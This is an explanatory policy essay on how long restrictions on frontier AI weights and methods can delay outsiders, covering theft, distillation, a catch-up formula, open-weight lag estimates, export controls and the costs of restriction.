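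## How long could restrictions on AI information last?

A restriction on an AI capability lasts until outsiders get the capability by other means. They can do this in five ways, which affect model weights and algorithmic insights differently.

| Route | Effect on model weights | Effect on algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Outsiders can run the finished model at once | Outsiders learn the method, but must still train a model |
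| Publication | Anyone can run the model, permanently | Anyone can use the method |
| Imitation through outputs | Outsiders can train a partial copy | Small, though outputs may hint at the method |
| Independent rediscovery | Indirect, by helping outsiders train an equivalent | The secret is over |
| Falling training costs | Outsiders can afford to train an equivalent | None directly, though old methods lose their value |

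### Theft, publication and imitation

Theft is the fastest way around restrictions. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, said the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes. That makes them hard, but not impossible, to steal. An algorithmic secret may be easier to steal because it may fit in a single sentence. Someone who steals the weights gets the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

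The thefts Toner listed involved material used to develop models, not finished models. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding took confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips, and in January 2026 became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American companies. Companies may guard model weights better than this other material, or a theft of weights may have gone unnoticed.

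Publication spreads a model further than theft does, since a thief usually has reasons to keep the file private. Publication is also permanent, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can train away a published model's safeguards. A restriction on one developer therefore lasts only until a rival willing to publish its model reaches the same capability.

Rivals can also learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Toner cited a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but it can't reproduce a whole model. Toner thought it unlikely that distillation was the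 main reason Chinese companies keep up, and warned Congress against assuming that their progress comes only from theft.

Imitating a model requires access to its answers, so imitation threatens models that companies sell more than models they keep in the laboratory. The unreleased systems behind the recent code-breaking discoveries, for example, have no public answers to copy. A company that sells its model can look for suspicious accounts, but many of the available measures against imitation would also block honest customers.

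### A catch-up calculation

Even if nobody steals, publishes or imitates anything, better methods keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes C0 operations today, that an outsider can afford C1, and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years the requirement has fallen to C0/g^t. The outsider catches up when that equals C1, so

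t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

An outsider who can afford a hundredth of the necessary computation catches up in about 2.6 years if g is 6, and in 4.2 years if g is 3.

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many tests on one scale to compare models across years. The paper describes its estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The threefold figure appears in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report. It is based on language models from 2012 to 2023, for which the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

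Estimates for other periods and tasks differ even more. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would take almost nine years to close. All these estimates are averages over general tests, and the rate for a particular ability, such as helping someone design a virus, could be faster or slower.

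A larger gap in computation adds relatively little time. An outsider with a thousandth of the computation, instead of a hundredth, needs another 1.3 years at g = 6, or 2.1 years at g = 3.

The formula also assumes that the outsider's budget stays the same. RAND reports that the computation used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If an outsider's computation also grew that fast while methods improved threefold a year, the outsider would close a hundredfold gap in 1.7 years instead of 4.2. g may also rise. Toner told senators that frontier companies increasingly use their own models to automate their work, and that many researchers think this could lead to runaway progress. The companies with the strongest models would benefit first, and outsiders would benefit as the methods spread.

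If companies kept their methods secret and this lowered the outsiders' g from 6 to 3, a hundredfold gap would take about 1.6 years longer to close. Secrecy couldn't lower g to 1, because outsiders make their own discoveries. A spy who stole methods worth a tenfold saving would narrow the hundredfold gap to tenfold and halve the delay. Stealing the weights would eliminate the delay, except for the time needed to find enough chips to run the model.

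### How far behind open-weight models are

In practice, the delay before capabilities become public has been much shorter. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to the research group Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch took the leading open model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag grew to six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

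Epoch thinks these figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for the public ones. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best models, so outsiders' comparisons can miss the most capable ones.

Two governments have made similar estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The U.S. Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, had roughly the general ability of a closed model from the previous December and matched one from February at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of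 2025.

The shorter figure came from 70 narrow tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI treated the simulations as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also cautioned that two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April, and that open models might not repeat them as quickly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a lag of six to seven months for hacking, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The lag is months by every measure, but it isn't clear whether it is shrinking.

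Epoch's data also allow a rough test of the catch-up formula. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after training it with about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh as many operations and released its weights in January 2026. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. By the formula, an elevenfold gap should take 1.4 years to close at g = 6, or 2.2 years at g = 3, but Moonshot roughly matched GPT-5's score in less than six months.

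One pair of models is weak evidence, and OpenAI may have used more computation than it needed. But the formula also leaves out most of what a well-funded rival can do. Moonshot could read published research, hire experienced people and, if Anthropic's accusation is right, train on the answers of American models. When at least one outsider is a capable company and the model it is trying to match is commercially available, the formula probably gives something close to an upper limit.

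The limit applies even to people who could never train a model, because they only have to wait for someone else to publish one. They may need expensive chips to run the largest open models, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### Can companies keep their methods secret?

Companies could try to lengthen the delay by guarding what they know. RAND's report describes five levels of security for algorithmic insights, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last. It lists 44 ways an insight could leak and draws on a 2025 workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts.

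The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of data, programmes to detect disloyal insiders and separation between parts of the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could manage this level without changing its character. The top two levels, which defend against attackers backed by capable states, would change how people work. They include isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of this may be impossible without the government's help, and some could take years to prepare.

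Leaks through people are the hardest to stop. The experts considered spying through human contacts highly feasible for every class of attacker. This is the judgment of a small group rather than a measurement, but it fits the history of Los Alamos. The most valuable insights can also be hard to protect. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough that someone could reveal it in a casual conversation.

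The report's main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which Szilard blamed for slowing American work on the bomb. An AI company that compartmentalised its research could lose some of the lead it was trying to protect.

Even if a company had perfect security, others could still rediscover its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an insight stays valuable its "shelf life," which ends when another party discovers it or a better method replaces it. Some insights last for weeks and others for years. Some advances are also visible to customers. When a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, competitors can see that the approach works, just as the Soviets could see after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked.

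A stolen training method, unlike stolen weights, is useful only to somebody with chips, data and skilled engineers. Secrecy about training is therefore mostly a matter between large companies and states. But further training and better prompting of a finished model are fairly inexpensive, so a small team could use them to improve a public model. If the aim is to prevent misuse by amateurs, these methods may deserve more protection than major discoveries about training.

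### Where export controls can still act

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that export controls on digital goods such as software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical ones. The histories of encryption and nuclear weapons both support this. Customs officers can stop a crate of centrifuge parts more easily than a file, which can cross a border many times before anyone asks for a licence.

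Whether a frontier model should be classed with the files depends on how its developer offers it. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, many advanced models now work as remote services, so the technology stays in one place while customers everywhere use it. Hosting also depends on hardware, and CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* points out that a given stock of chips can handle only so much work at once. Sherman's generalisation therefore applies fully to published weights but only partly to a model that stays on its developer's machines.

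Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at "the right chokepoints". Chips are the most obvious candidate, because controlling them limits who can train a rival model and how many copies anyone can run. Unpublished weights are another, because a licence requirement can stop a company from sending them abroad while no one else has them.

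The catch-up formula gives a rough estimate of how much delay chip controls might add. If the controls have tripled the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories, as Aschenbrenner guessed, they add about seven months at g = 6 and exactly a year at g = 3. Both are longer than the open-weight lag of four months.

But chip controls also give developers a reason to use computing power more efficiently, and every improvement they publish raises g for everyone else. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but says DeepSeek still built a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors by managing memory better and using synthetic data. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes that chip controls can delay China but can't secure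 a lasting American lead, and recommends that the government combine them with investment in research.

Governments could also slow publication itself. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing both signalled in July 2026 that they might restrict open-weight models. China was reportedly considering its own export restrictions. These could lengthen the lag more than any American rule, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. But China may not impose them. According to an August article in Tech Policy Press, the Chinese government embraces open models but puts equal stress on control, and hasn't decided how to balance the two.

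### What a delay can buy

A delay of a few months may help a great deal if people use it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

Suppose a defence takes twelve months to build, and work on it starts when the first company develops a dangerous capability. If an open model with the same capability appears after four months, the public is exposed for eight months. If a restriction delays the open model to ten months, the exposure falls to two months, a reduction of three-quarters. Delaying it beyond twelve months would add no protection against that threat. If nobody starts on the defence until the open model appears, the restriction only postpones the twelve months of exposure.

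The value of a delay therefore depends on how long the defence takes, which varies a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI hope to replace their vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, so keeping an attack secret for six months could cover most of the work at those two companies. Slower organisations would need longer. For ordinary software, the weakest step may be the last one, getting updates to users. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. A longer lag between closed and open models would have helped, but so would faster updates.

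Biological defenses take longer to put in place. The new rules on buying synthetic DNA won't apply even to NIH grantees until July 2027. If a closed model with dangerous knowledge of virology appeared in December 2026, and open models followed at the recent pace, a comparable open model would arrive between April and July 2027. Stockpiling vaccines or improving ventilation would take years, so a delay of months would cover only a small part of the time needed unless governments had started earlier.

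Complete secrecy can also keep defenders from using the time it gains. Software companies can't repair flaws that nobody tells them about, and designers of screening systems need to know what the newest models can do. A restriction probably improves safety most when it keeps a capability from the public but gives defenders early access. Managed access does this for data on AI-designed proteins.

### What it costs in research and trust

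Restricting weights makes some research impossible, including safety studies that AISI says require direct access to a model's weights. AISI notes that its own Model Transparency team does such work. Open models also let hospitals and companies handle sensitive information on their own machines. Delaying publication by several months would hurt these users, but much less than a permanent ban, because they could keep using slightly older models. This is a reason to give any restriction an expiry date. If a comparable model will be public within a year anyway, a restriction that lasts longer than that mainly burdens people who obey it.

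The harm to trust is harder to measure. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two models in June 2026, the company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide for 18 days. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight alternatives and showed foreign customers that Washington had found a "kill switch". R Street, a free-market think tank, doesn't count the customers who left. Still, a foreign bank or ministry choosing a supplier has good reason to consider the episode. If enough of them switch, their money could help the restricted company's rivals buy chips, and the restriction would stop working sooner.

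The June order also shows that a government may have little time when others are close behind. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) interprets the order's reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. Competition may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had also agreed to extra safeguards.

A company could keep a training method secret for as long as possible and still report what the resulting model can do. Toner wants companies to disclose how they test their models for dangerous abilities, what they find, and how much they use AI to automate their own research, if necessary only to the government or an independent auditor. Little of this would help a competitor build a better model.
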